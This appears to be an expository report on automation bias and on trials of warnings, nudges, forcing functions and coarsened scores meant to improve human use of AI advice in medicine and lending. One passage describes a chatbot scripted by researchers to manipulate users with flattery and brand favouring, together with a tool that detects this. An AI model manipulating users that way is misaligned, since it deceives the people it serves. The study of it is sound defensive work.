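# Testing whether debiasing interventions improve AI-assisted decisions in real work

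## How people misuse AI advice, and how researchers try to correct it

AI decision support is software that advises a person who makes the final decision. Hospitals use it to read scans and check prescriptions, and courts and companies use it to estimate risks. People sometimes follow incorrect advice or reject correct advice. Researchers have tested many debiasing interventions for both mistakes, meaning any training, warning, interface change or procedure intended to reduce a systematic error of judgment.

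*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press article in AuntMinnie, describes one mammogram from a British experiment. Three years of follow-up had shown it to be normal. Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme first read it without AI, and six marked a spot as suspicious enough to call the woman back. Six weeks later, the same ten read it again with a commercial AI tool, which outlined three regions and gave two of them a suspicion score of 35% and the third a score of 10%. All three outlines were false alarms, yet only two readers marked a spot. Most of the readers had rejected wrong advice, and as a group they did better with it than without it. The low scores may have reassured them, or a second look at the same image may have helped. Because the unaided reading always came first, it is impossible to separate the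 two effects.

Advice is either right or wrong, and a person either follows it or rejects it, which gives four combinations:

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | A correct decision | Underreliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | The person catches the AI's error |

When someone grows more sceptical of AI advice in general, some of their decisions move from the left column to the right in both rows. They avoid some of the AI's errors but also reject some correct advice. The table also records only what people did, so a doctor who would have made the AI's mistake without any help is still counted in the overreliance cell. Formal measures of reliance therefore compare the final decision with one made before the advice appeared.

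Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review focused on health care, noted that most research shows better overall performance with decision support, but that people often fail to recognize the new errors it can introduce. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) divides these errors into commission errors, in which the user follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which the user misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Omission errors fit the table if the absence of a flag counts as advice, since an unmarked scan looks like a scan with nothing wrong.

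People may handle an AI's missed cancers and its false alarms very differently. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) report the British experiment in *Automation bias in action*. Its 60 cases included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 false alarms. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity, the share they caught, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. On the false alarms, their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. So the readers rejected many false alarms but missed cancers they had found without help. The study had only ten readers, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

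### The Dratsch experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which the researchers planted errors in the advice. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard grading of breast findings that guides what happens to the patient next. Each image had a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

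When the AI's suggestion was correct, experience made almost no difference. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. The very experienced group had only five members, who averaged more than 15 years in practice according to the journal's press release, RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that made a breast look more suspicious than it was.

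Both kinds of misuse appear in these numbers. When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists in every group rejected it and chose a wrong category in about one reading in five. Overreliance is harder to measure. The inexperienced radiologists were wrong in about 80% of the cases with a wrong suggestion, but they may have chosen a different wrong category in some of them, so they followed the AI's wrong suggestion in at most about 80% of these cases.

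The study is now old, and its suggestions did not come from a working AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, considers it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but declines to apply its figures to practice. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and the readings had no consequences for any patient. Dratsch and colleagues also acknowledged, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, that they had no comparison with reading without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 cases the same radiologists would have got right alone. The experiment does show that wrong advice can lead even experienced specialists away from the correct answer.

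### Why people follow wrong advice

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why people misuse AI advice, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. One is anchoring, in which people keep their later judgments close to the first answer they see. De Brito Duarte and Campos point out in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024) that people who form an opinion before seeing the AI's advice can anchor on that opinion instead, and hold on to it when the AI disagrees.

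A study led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, compared showing radiologists an AI's advice before and after they made their own reading. His team shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category and showed them to six radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when the wrong advice came first, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When it came second, they gave up a correct first reading to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). If seeing the AI's answer first were the main problem, the gap should be larger. The second figure is, if anything, low, because a radiologist whose first reading was already wrong had no correct answer to give up. Six readers at one centre are too few to settle the matter, but anchoring on the AI's answer does not seem to fully explain the errors.

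Another proposed mechanism is that people accept AI suggestions to save effort. Checking a suggestion takes more work than accepting it, so people take what *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes as the cognitive path of least resistance. If so, people should be most likely to miss the system's errors when they are busy and have come to trust it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists these conditions: a system that has generally been reliable, several tasks at once, and the end of a shift. Eye-tracking data from Taib and colleagues weakly support this explanation. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers' eyes settled on the image 0.44 times a second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it.

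Lyell and colleagues tested the effort account more directly and found no support for it. They interrupted some participants mid-task and put nearly three times as much information into some of the cases, but neither change affected how often people made errors when the advice was bad. They also cite earlier research in which some people looked up all the information they needed to spot an error but still made it.

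That suggests misplaced confidence in the system rather than laziness. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people never consult easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes an instance of the strong form involving automation but not AI. A nurse took a drug from an automated dispensing cabinet, noticed that the cabinet's display did not match the patient's medication record, and believed the display. The patient received 300 mg of diltiazem, a heart drug, instead of the epilepsy drug Dilantin, and by the next morning had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

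In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed a BI-RADS category after seeing the AI's output gave mixed reasons. Some said the AI had pointed to a finding they had overlooked, while others said they trusted it more than their own first judgment. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A resident who looks at the image again has used the advice well, but one who only becomes more confident gains nothing if the AI is wrong. People can misplace their confidence in human advice too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar degree whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

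The last proposed mechanism is diffusion of responsibility, in which people hand over part of the responsibility along with part of the task. PSQH notes a suggestion that this makes them less vigilant. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports possible evidence of this from a simulation with radiology residents. When residents had classified an image correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. The reverse, a wrong classification with the right management, occurred in 4.3% of evaluations. The paper describes this as delegation, but it could equally be misplaced confidence, with residents trusting their own reading of the image but relying on the AI for management.

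De Brito Duarte and Campos list algorithm aversion and loss aversion as explanations for underreliance. Algorithm aversion leads people to dismiss advice because a machine produced it. With loss aversion, the AI's false alarms weigh more heavily on people than its misses and discourage them from using the system. Much of this reasoning comes from general psychology. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, on breast imaging, marks several of the biases it discusses as theoretical because direct evidence from that field is still scarce.

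### The families of intervention

A remedy can change either the person who decides or the setting they decide in. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024) use this distinction to organize *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, their review of 100 experiments, most of them without AI. They use "debiasing" more narrowly than this report does, to mean changing the person through training, warnings or feedback on past decisions. They call changing the setting "choice architecture". It includes nudges, such as a new default or a different layout, and requires no extra effort from the person deciding.

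Training tells people that a bias exists or teaches them a habit of thought against it. The habit Fasolo and colleagues encountered most often was thinking of arguments against one's own first belief. In one experiment, this corrected anchoring in employee performance reviews. For AI advice, Pesapane's team proposes teaching radiologists how these systems commonly fail and reviewing cases in which human and AI disagreed. A trained skill may carry over to cases nobody foresaw, but people have to remember to use it when they make a decision.

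Warnings remind people of the risk while they work, without training them first. The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. It requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of automation bias, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* explains. But awareness may not be enough. Lyell and colleagues told all their participants that the alerts had occasionally been incorrect and that they should always double-check, yet most were still misled by false alerts. Because everyone got the warning, the experiment cannot show how much it helped.

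A cognitive forcing function is designed to make the user think before accepting advice. The software may ask for the user's own answer first, delay the advice, show it only on request or have the user go through a checklist. De Brito Duarte and Campos warn that this can introduce another bias. Someone who has already committed to an answer may treat a matching AI answer as proof and dismiss a conflicting one, so a step that reduces overreliance can increase underreliance.

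Confidence cues tell users how sure the system is. RSNA's account of the Dratsch study gives the example of showing the probability of each output. If those probabilities are accurate, users can reserve close checking for the doubtful cases. But the cues don't help users catch errors the system is confident about. De Brito Duarte and Campos also cite research in which information about an AI's accuracy itself became an anchor and lowered trust.

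Designers can also change what the AI shows alongside its recommendation. Heatmaps mark the parts of an image that drove the recommendation, so a radiologist can see whether it was based on a lesion. In Pesapane's study, heatmaps were associated with a drop of about half in both error rates. Explanations in general have a weaker record. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed the research in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. They prefer designs that push people to verify the AI's advice.

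A simpler change is to move the threshold at which the system raises a flag. The British team wants developers to prioritise missing fewer cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false alarms. But readers take longer on cases with more flags. AuntMinnie reports that they spent a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more flags, against 25 seconds on cases with none.

Incentives change the consequences of a mistake for the person who makes it. Dratsch suggested in the RSNA release that people who feel accountable for their own decisions show less automation bias. A hospital could try to increase accountability by asking doctors to sign a written reason each time they disagree with the AI. Such measures most directly address diffusion of responsibility, but they could backfire if doctors find it safer to agree with the AI and avoid writing a reason.

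Some of these interventions change both the decider and the setting. A forcing function, for example, alters the screen and also demands thought, so it is closest to the six experiments that Fasolo and colleagues class as "dual". A more serious difficulty with borrowing from choice architecture is that a default works when somebody knows the better option beforehand, as with a pension plan. With AI advice, nobody knows in a given case whether it is better to accept or reject, so either default will sometimes be wrong. The remaining changes to the setting mostly make errors easier to see. In the review, only 5 of the 32 experiments on changing the decider took place in the field, compared with 22 of the 62 on choice architecture. None of the review's 100 experiments tested the two approaches against each other.

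### What a study consists of

The experiment by Lyell and colleagues predates current AI, but it has all the parts of a typical study. The participants were 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree. The cases were nine invented patients, each with a list of drugs to prescribe from. An expert panel helped place one dangerous drug in each list. The advice came as pop-up alerts. Correct alerts flagged the dangerous drug, incorrect alerts missed it and flagged a safe drug instead, and some cases had no alerts. For the comparison, every student worked under all of these conditions, with patients randomly assigned to conditions. The outcomes were the number of dangerous drugs prescribed and the number of safe drugs withheld.

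Students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of cases without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts, and 77.8% with incorrect alerts. They withheld a safe drug in 64.3% of cases with false alerts, compared with 7.4% without alerts. The condition without alerts, which Dratsch and colleagues lacked, lets readers measure the harm from bad advice and the benefit from correct advice against the same baseline.

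A trial of a remedy must also compare people or cases that get the remedy with others that do not. In Pesapane's study, all the radiologists read the images with plain AI first and with heatmaps at least a month later, so some of the improvement may come from practice or from having seen the images before. Random assignment to one condition or the other would remove that doubt.

The outcome a trial measures determines which question it can answer. A narrow question is whether people change their behaviour, for example by following wrong advice less often or looking at an image for longer. A broader one is whether they make better decisions across all cases, including those in which the AI was right. An intervention can change behaviour as intended and still make decisions worse. Suppose that an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and that a warning leads people to reject 10 more of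 the wrong suggestions. The warning has reduced overreliance, but if it also leads people to reject 20 more of the 950 right suggestions, they make ten more wrong decisions overall than before.

Researchers must also test whether the people affected fare better, because a wrong decision does not always have consequences for them. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, while unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10%. Measuring consequences for patients requires real patients, usually a great many. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez describes, compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with standard reading by two radiologists among 105,934 women. Cancers found between screening rounds numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without,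 close enough that the researchers could claim only that AI-supported reading was no worse. Even this trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. A remedy for overreliance can help only when the AI errs, so its effect on such counts would be even harder to detect.

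## The case for testing with constructed cases

Researchers who study a remedy for overreliance in real work must wait for the AI to make mistakes and then work out which of its advice was wrong. They can avoid the wait by using constructed cases, or vignettes, which are written or simulated cases that participants decide without real consequences. The researchers know the right answer to each case and choose beforehand whether the AI's advice will be right or wrong.

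One argument for constructed cases is that researchers need fewer decisions to test whether people catch an AI's errors. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of real cases. If 72 doctors each judge three vignettes with wrong advice, researchers get 216 chances to see whether someone catches an error. In live work they would need about 4,320 decisions to get as many, and experts would have to review all of them to find the errors.

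A stronger argument for constructed cases is that they can show whether wrong advice causes doctors' mistakes. In real work, an AI probably makes more mistakes on difficult cases, where doctors also go wrong without help. If a hospital's doctors do badly whenever the AI is wrong, the advice may have misled them, or the cases may have been hard. With constructed cases, researchers can show the same patient to two groups of doctors and give one group right advice and the other wrong advice. Because both groups face the same difficulty, any difference between their decisions comes from the advice. A hospital could not run this experiment on real patients, because it would have to give its doctors wrong advice deliberately.

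Giving every participant the same cases also removes much of the noise. On a ward, one doctor may see ten straightforward patients and another ten difficult ones, so a trial needs a large sample for such differences to average out. When all participants judge the same six vignettes, these differences disappear, and a few dozen people may be enough to detect an effect. Sánchez credits the study by Dratsch and colleagues with strong internal validity, partly because it compared each radiologist's readings under right and wrong suggestions. However, recruiting more doctors makes the estimate more precise only for those six vignettes and doesn't help predict the effect on other cases.

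Constructed cases are also an inexpensive way to screen out ineffective interventions. If a warning doesn't help people who have an hour to spend on six patients and receive wrong advice on three of them, a hospital has little reason to expect it to help much on a busy shift. But this screening can also reject an intervention that would work in practice, because people who know they are in an experiment may already be alert, leaving fewer errors for the intervention to correct.

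### How much harm wrong advice does

A group led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan has run two trials with doctors who used ChatGPT. The earlier trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), included 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ready-made advice from GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, as well as the usual medical references. The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive error-free advice on every case, and the other half to receive advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

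Three physicians graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 8.3 to 19.7. Doctors with error-free advice also named the right diagnosis more often, in 90.5% of cases compared with 76.1%.

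These averages cover all six patients, but the advice was wrong on only three. If the errors did no damage on the other three, the loss on the affected patients was about 28 points, twice the average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the averages also include some doctors whom the errors could not have misled.

The trial shows that a small sample can work well when the effect is large. In their AEA RCT Registry entry, *Trust or Verify?*, the researchers planned for 25 doctors in each group and expected to be able to detect a difference of 8 points. They recruited slightly fewer and still found a clear effect. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice, and nobody worked without AI. Part of the 14-point difference may therefore be help that the doctors given bad advice did not get, rather than harm caused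 by the errors.

### A nudge for doctors who use ChatGPT

The group then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 72 physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's advice either alone or with a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. Participants needed at least ten hours of training in ChatGPT or a similar system, according to the trial's registry entry, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces under the same title. The six vignettes were modified real cases, each with the patient's complaint, history, examination and first laboratory results. The researchers generated the advice in advance so that prompt-writing skill would not affect the results. They inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations, and both groups received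 the same advice in random order. As before, the physicians could open the advice or ignore it.

Doctors in the nudge group saw two cues when they opened the advice. One, at the top of the panel, was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets. The researchers call this an anchoring cue because it gives doctors a realistic figure to start from before they read the recommendation, to keep their expectations modest.

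A percentage rating and a traffic light for the particular recommendation appeared below it. Three language models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the mean of their ratings set the colour. The light was red if the mean was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but under 100%, and green only if it was 100%. The standard warning about AI stayed on the screen even when the light was green. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, ratings of 60%, 70% and 85% would average about 72% and turn the light red.

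Syfrah (2026), another copy of the registry entry, lists the points that graders could award for each case:

| What the doctor gave | Points |
|---|---|
| Three leading diagnoses | 1 for each plausible one |
| Findings for and against each diagnosis | 1 for each correct one |
| The most likely diagnosis | 9 for a reasonable answer, 18 for the most accurate one |
| Up to three next steps | 0.5 for each partly correct one, 1 for each fully correct one |

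The graders, who did not know which group each doctor was in, converted the points into a percentage. The final diagnosis counts heavily, so a doctor who accepts the AI's wrong diagnosis loses far more points than one who orders a poor test. Qazi and colleagues found that the nudge group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). The true benefit on these vignettes could therefore be anywhere from very small to nearly twice the estimate.

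The main outcome matches the plan, but the sample size does not. The protocol by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), which has the same title as the paper, is dated December 26, 2025, about three weeks before the first doctor enrolled, and the registry entry specifies the same kind of composite score. The registered target was 50 doctors, and it was still 50 when the researchers updated the entry in March 2026, about two months before they posted results for 72. If they chose the larger number without looking at the scores, it only makes the estimate more precise. If they looked first and then recruited more, the risk of a false positive would be higher than the P value indicates. This could matter because the group's own calculation for the 2025 trial implies that an effect of 7.6 points was near the smallest that a trial of 50 doctors could detect.

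The score also measures something slightly different from what the registry entry sets out to test, which is whether the nudge reduces uncritical acceptance of incorrect advice. It averages all six cases, including the three where ChatGPT was right. That is a strength, since a nudge that made doctors distrust everything would lower the score on those three. But the average alone cannot show how much of the gain came from catching errors. The researchers also planned to compare the nudge's effect under different colours of the light, which bears more directly on this question.

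### Did the light make doctors think?

The traffic light reminded doctors to be careful, but it also gave them information. A red light on a flawed recommendation showed that other AI systems had rated it as doubtful, which the doctors may not have known. A doctor could score better by distrusting whatever was red, without thinking any harder about the patient. The improvement would then come from a second opinion, and the doctor would be relying on automation as much as before.

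Because everyone in the nudge group saw both cues, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. A third group could have seen only ChatGPT's general accuracy, and a fourth could have seen a reminder to check the advice, as prominent as the light but with no information about the case. A hospital might not care which part works if patients benefit, but it would if it wanted to use the nudge with a different AI or on different cases, because a second opinion helps only if it is better than chance at finding the errors.

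The planted errors may have made that task easier than it would be in practice. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three models were rating advice that a language model might never have given. One of the three was GPT-5.1, apparently the same model that had produced the original advice. It may detect an error that a person inserted but approve a mistake of its own, because it still rates the reasoning behind it as sound. Models from other companies would probably catch some of GPT-5.1's own mistakes but may share others. The researchers pooled the three models' ratings to limit the effect of one badly calibrated model, but pooling helps only where the models err independently.

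This doubt is easy to test without doctors. The researchers could collect unaltered ChatGPT recommendations for patients whose diagnosis is certain, have the same three models rate them, and count how many wrong recommendations get a red light. They would also need to count how many correct ones do, because each of those red lights may push a doctor towards underreliance. If the light performs as well on natural errors as on planted ones, the trial's result becomes much more convincing.

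### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are harder for a doctor to ignore than a traffic light. They came from medicine, where doctors used checklists, deliberate pauses before settling on a diagnosis, and instructions to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They argued that people decide whether to follow an AI based on a general impression of its competence, and rarely study each recommendation and its explanation. Just having an explanation there can strengthen that impression. On this account, better explanations won't help unless something also makes people read them.

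Their experiment had 199 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Judges and clinicians are hard and expensive to recruit, so the researchers chose a subject that anyone can understand. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten options. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had supposedly recognized and suggested four replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour.

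One group worked without AI. Two groups saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and for one of these the screen also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The remaining three groups each had a different forcing function:

- **On demand:** participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** participants made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
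- **Wait:** participants looked at a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

People with a forcing function followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and explanation at once, but they still followed some when they would have done better alone. The designs that reduced overreliance the most also got the worst ratings from users, who found them more difficult and trusted them less. An experimenter can make participants use a tool they dislike for a session, but doctors who dislike a tool may click through its questions without reading them or ask the hospital to remove it.

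The benefit was also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", a personality trait describing how motivated someone is to think hard, to check whether forcing functions would widen existing differences between people. They found that it did, because participants high in this trait benefited more. A forcing function may therefore help least the people who are most inclined to accept advice without checking it.

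Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among participants low in need for cognition. The pattern across participants matches the uneven benefit that Buçinca and colleagues found, but the overall result differs from theirs. The experiment had nearly twice as many participants as theirs, so a small sample is not an obvious explanation, although a null result can never exclude a small effect.

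The tasks may explain part of the difference. A second look at a photograph of a meal can reveal the bread, but more thought about a psychiatric case may reveal nothing that settles whether the patient will become violent. Extra thought helps only if it reveals a reason to doubt the advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. If forcing functions have the same limit, they should work best where errors are easy to verify, and a vignette study with obvious planted errors would make them look more useful than they are.

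In their own experiment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared forcing, which required people to write a response to a warning, with the warning alone. Their browser tool monitors a conversation with a chatbot and alerts the user when the chatbot uses a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or favouring a particular brand. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to steer them. Without the tool, people followed the manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time. An alert at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the alert, they followed the recommendations 63.0% of the time, which did not differ reliably from either other rate. The written response may have made the alert less effective, or the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that it helped.

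People who received the simple alert changed their choices without becoming better at spotting manipulation. In every group, most participants never marked a manipulative message, and self-reported awareness did not differ significantly between groups. If the researchers had measured only awareness, they would have concluded that the alert was useless. They could also wrongly conclude that training works if it teaches people to describe a bias but doesn't change their decisions.

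### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, measured the effect of a warning by comparing people who received one with people who did not, a comparison that Lyell and colleagues lacked. Across three experiments, they showed a total of 616 participants images of tissue containing dark and light cells, and asked them to decide whether a patient had a disease according to which colour was more common. They invented the disease, the images and the AI for ethical reasons and so that nobody's medical knowledge could influence the result.

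Each participant worked with an AI that erred in only one direction, either finding disease in healthy patients or missing it in sick ones. After classifying 60 images with the AI, participants classified another 25 without it. The second phase tested whether they had absorbed the AI's bias, as people had in an earlier study by the same researchers.

In their first experiment, Vicente and Matute told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told another that it was correct 80% of the time, and told a third nothing about its accuracy. People told about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and picked up less of the AI's bias than people told about the accuracy. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be mistaken or biased also reduced how much of the bias people picked up. The third experiment added a group that received the warning but worked without AI throughout.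 This group made fewer errors than people who had the AI, even those who had received the warning, so the warning removed only part of the AI's harmful effect.

These results suggest that the nudge Qazi's group tested might make doctors more careful if its first cue stated how often ChatGPT is wrong instead of how often it is right. But the evidence on wording is mixed. Vicente and Matute cite earlier work by Kim and Song in which information about accuracy made people less likely to accept the AI's recommendations, however the researchers phrased it.

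Vicente and Matute found no significant difference between false positives and false negatives, but readers in the British mammography experiment handled false alarms far better than missed cancers. The form of the advice may explain this. On a mammogram, a false alarm appears as an outline that readers can examine more closely, while a missed cancer is left unmarked. In the tissue task, participants received both kinds of error as plain recommendations. An experiment that turns a missed finding into an explicit statement may therefore underestimate how dangerous omissions are on a real screen.

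The tissue task also had clear rules that people could apply well by themselves, so someone who reacted to the warning by ignoring the AI completely would have done almost no worse. The task is good for detecting overreliance but barely useful for measuring the harm from underreliance that a warning might cause. That harm appears only when the AI has information that the person lacks.

### Realistic tasks outside live work

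Between invented diseases and real patients, researchers have a third option. They can take past cases whose outcome they already know, run a working AI on them, and ask professionals to decide each case again with nothing at stake. This keeps most of the advantages of vignettes, since the answer is certain, nobody is harmed and every participant can see the same cases. The errors are also ones the AI actually makes, not ones the researchers wrote, which would address the doubt about whether other models can detect natural errors as easily as planted ones.

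The British mammography experiment used cases on which the AI had made natural errors. The main difficulty with this method is that such errors are rare, so researchers have to include more of them than would occur in practice. The resulting high error rate may change people's behaviour, but the errors themselves are realistic.

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) applied the approach to lending. They recruited 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, who read simplified versions of real loan applications and approved the applicants they expected to repay on time. Participants earned ten cents for each correct decision. The researchers had trained an AI on repayment records from the lender Home Credit, and it scored each application.

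The intervention showed people less of what the AI had calculated. When a correct approval and a correct refusal earn the same reward, the best policy is to approve anyone more likely than not to repay. A cautious specialist may still refuse an applicant whose chance of repaying is 55%. If the screen shows only that the chance is above 50%, the specialist cannot distinguish this applicant from one with a 90% chance, judges both by what is typical of everyone above 50%, and approves both. The specialist makes a better decision with less information. Below 50%, the same change makes an overly generous specialist more likely to refuse.

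The method works only if the line is in the right place. Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that a good position is the score at which an ideal reasoner who saw only the AI's score would begin to approve. In this task, that is 50%. They therefore divided the specialists into five groups. One had no AI, one saw the exact score, and the other three each learned only whether the score was above a single line, set at 30%, 50% or 70%. The 30% and 70% lines served as placebos, because all three lines should have helped about equally if only simplicity mattered.

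The specialists with the 50% line were the most accurate. They beat those with the exact score by 4 percentage points and those without AI by 6, so the exact score alone added only about 2. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between the specialists' decisions and the best possible use of the information, leaving about 6 points of avoidable error. Specialists with the 50% line also decided about 7% faster than those with the exact score. The experiment is a good example of what a controlled design can do with a modest sample, because the placebo lines rule out an explanation that comparing two groups would have left open.

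The traffic light in the Qazi trial is also a coarse signal, but its boundaries were not calculated that way. They are set at ChatGPT's average accuracy and at 100%, and neither figure depends on when a doctor should change a diagnosis. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that designers often choose such bands by intuition. A version of the light with calculated boundaries would be easy to test on the same six vignettes.

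In the loan experiment, the specialists' own judgment added nothing to the prediction of repayment once the AI's score was known, so they could only gain by relying on the AI more. The tissue task had the opposite limitation, because participants could only gain by relying on the AI less. A doctor who has examined the patient, or a loan officer who has met the applicant, may still have information that the AI lacks, although Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that human experts increasingly have no such advantage. An intervention that pushes people with such information towards the AI, or away from it, will help in some cases and do harm in others, and neither experiment could measure that balance.

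### What the researchers leave to later work

These experiments show that wrong advice can cause mistakes, even among professionals who have had AI training, and that changing what people see on the screen can prevent some of them. The evidence for making people stop and think is weaker, because it comes largely from a task about meals and the benefit did not appear in a harder task. None of the experiments shows how many such mistakes occur in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a live trial in which doctors' notes showed no detectable sign of copying from the chatbot's assessments.

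The researchers name several gaps. Buçinca and colleagues see a new problem for designers in that forcing functions benefit some people more than others, and designers need something that also works for people who are less inclined to make an effort. Vicente and Matute point out that the law relies on human oversight of AI, although researchers cannot yet say when it works. Sánchez adds that fluent, assured language may make people more likely to accept a chatbot's errors than those of older systems, but the studies in his review did not test this directly. The Qazi trials cannot settle it either, because they used fluent advice throughout.

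For lending, Dreyfuss and Hoong want to adapt the signal to the individual. Men gained almost four times as much from AI assistance as women, although both were about equally accurate without it, and less experienced specialists gained more than their seniors. The researchers' statistical model predicts that accuracy would rise by another 2.5 percentage points on average if about 45% of specialists received a different line from the standard one. This prediction is based on data they had already collected, and a new experiment would have to confirm it.

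The Qazi trial also doesn't show how doctors would respond to the traffic light over time. They saw it in a single session of about 75 minutes, on at most six recommendations, while a doctor who used it every day would see it thousands of times. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research on computer security in which people paid less and less attention to repeated warnings, although varying a warning's appearance slowed the decline.

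## The case for requiring evidence from real decisions

When researchers design a vignette experiment, they set several conditions, often without meaning to. These include whether a doctor has grown used to a warning, how often the advice is wrong, how many cases each person judges in a row, whether a working AI produces the advice, who takes part, what consequences a mistake has, what participants know beyond the written case, and how much time they have.

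People who want evidence from real decisions can accept the results of such experiments and still argue that an intervention's benefit depends on these conditions. The same nudge may help under one set of conditions and do harm under another. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, suggest that the best measurements may come from realistic evaluations instead of one-off experiments in which crowd workers do stand-in tasks. The argument is easiest to check for the error rate, because that takes only arithmetic.

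### How often the advice is wrong

People who become more sceptical of an AI usually reject more of both its right and its wrong advice. Let *a* be the percentage-point increase in the share of wrong advice they reject, *b* the corresponding increase for right advice, and *p* the advice error rate, the share of cases in which the AI's advice is wrong. Suppose each extra rejection turns a wrong decision into a right one, or a right one into a wrong one. This happens with yes-or-no questions, because anyone who rejects the AI's answer must choose the other one.

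In the share *p* of cases where the advice is wrong, the intervention then turns wrong decisions into right ones at the rate *a*. In the remaining cases, it turns right decisions into wrong ones at the rate *b*. The overall effect is:

change in accuracy = *p* · *a* − (1 − *p*) · *b*

The gains and losses cancel when *p* = *b* / (*a* + *b*). Below that error rate, the intervention makes decisions worse.

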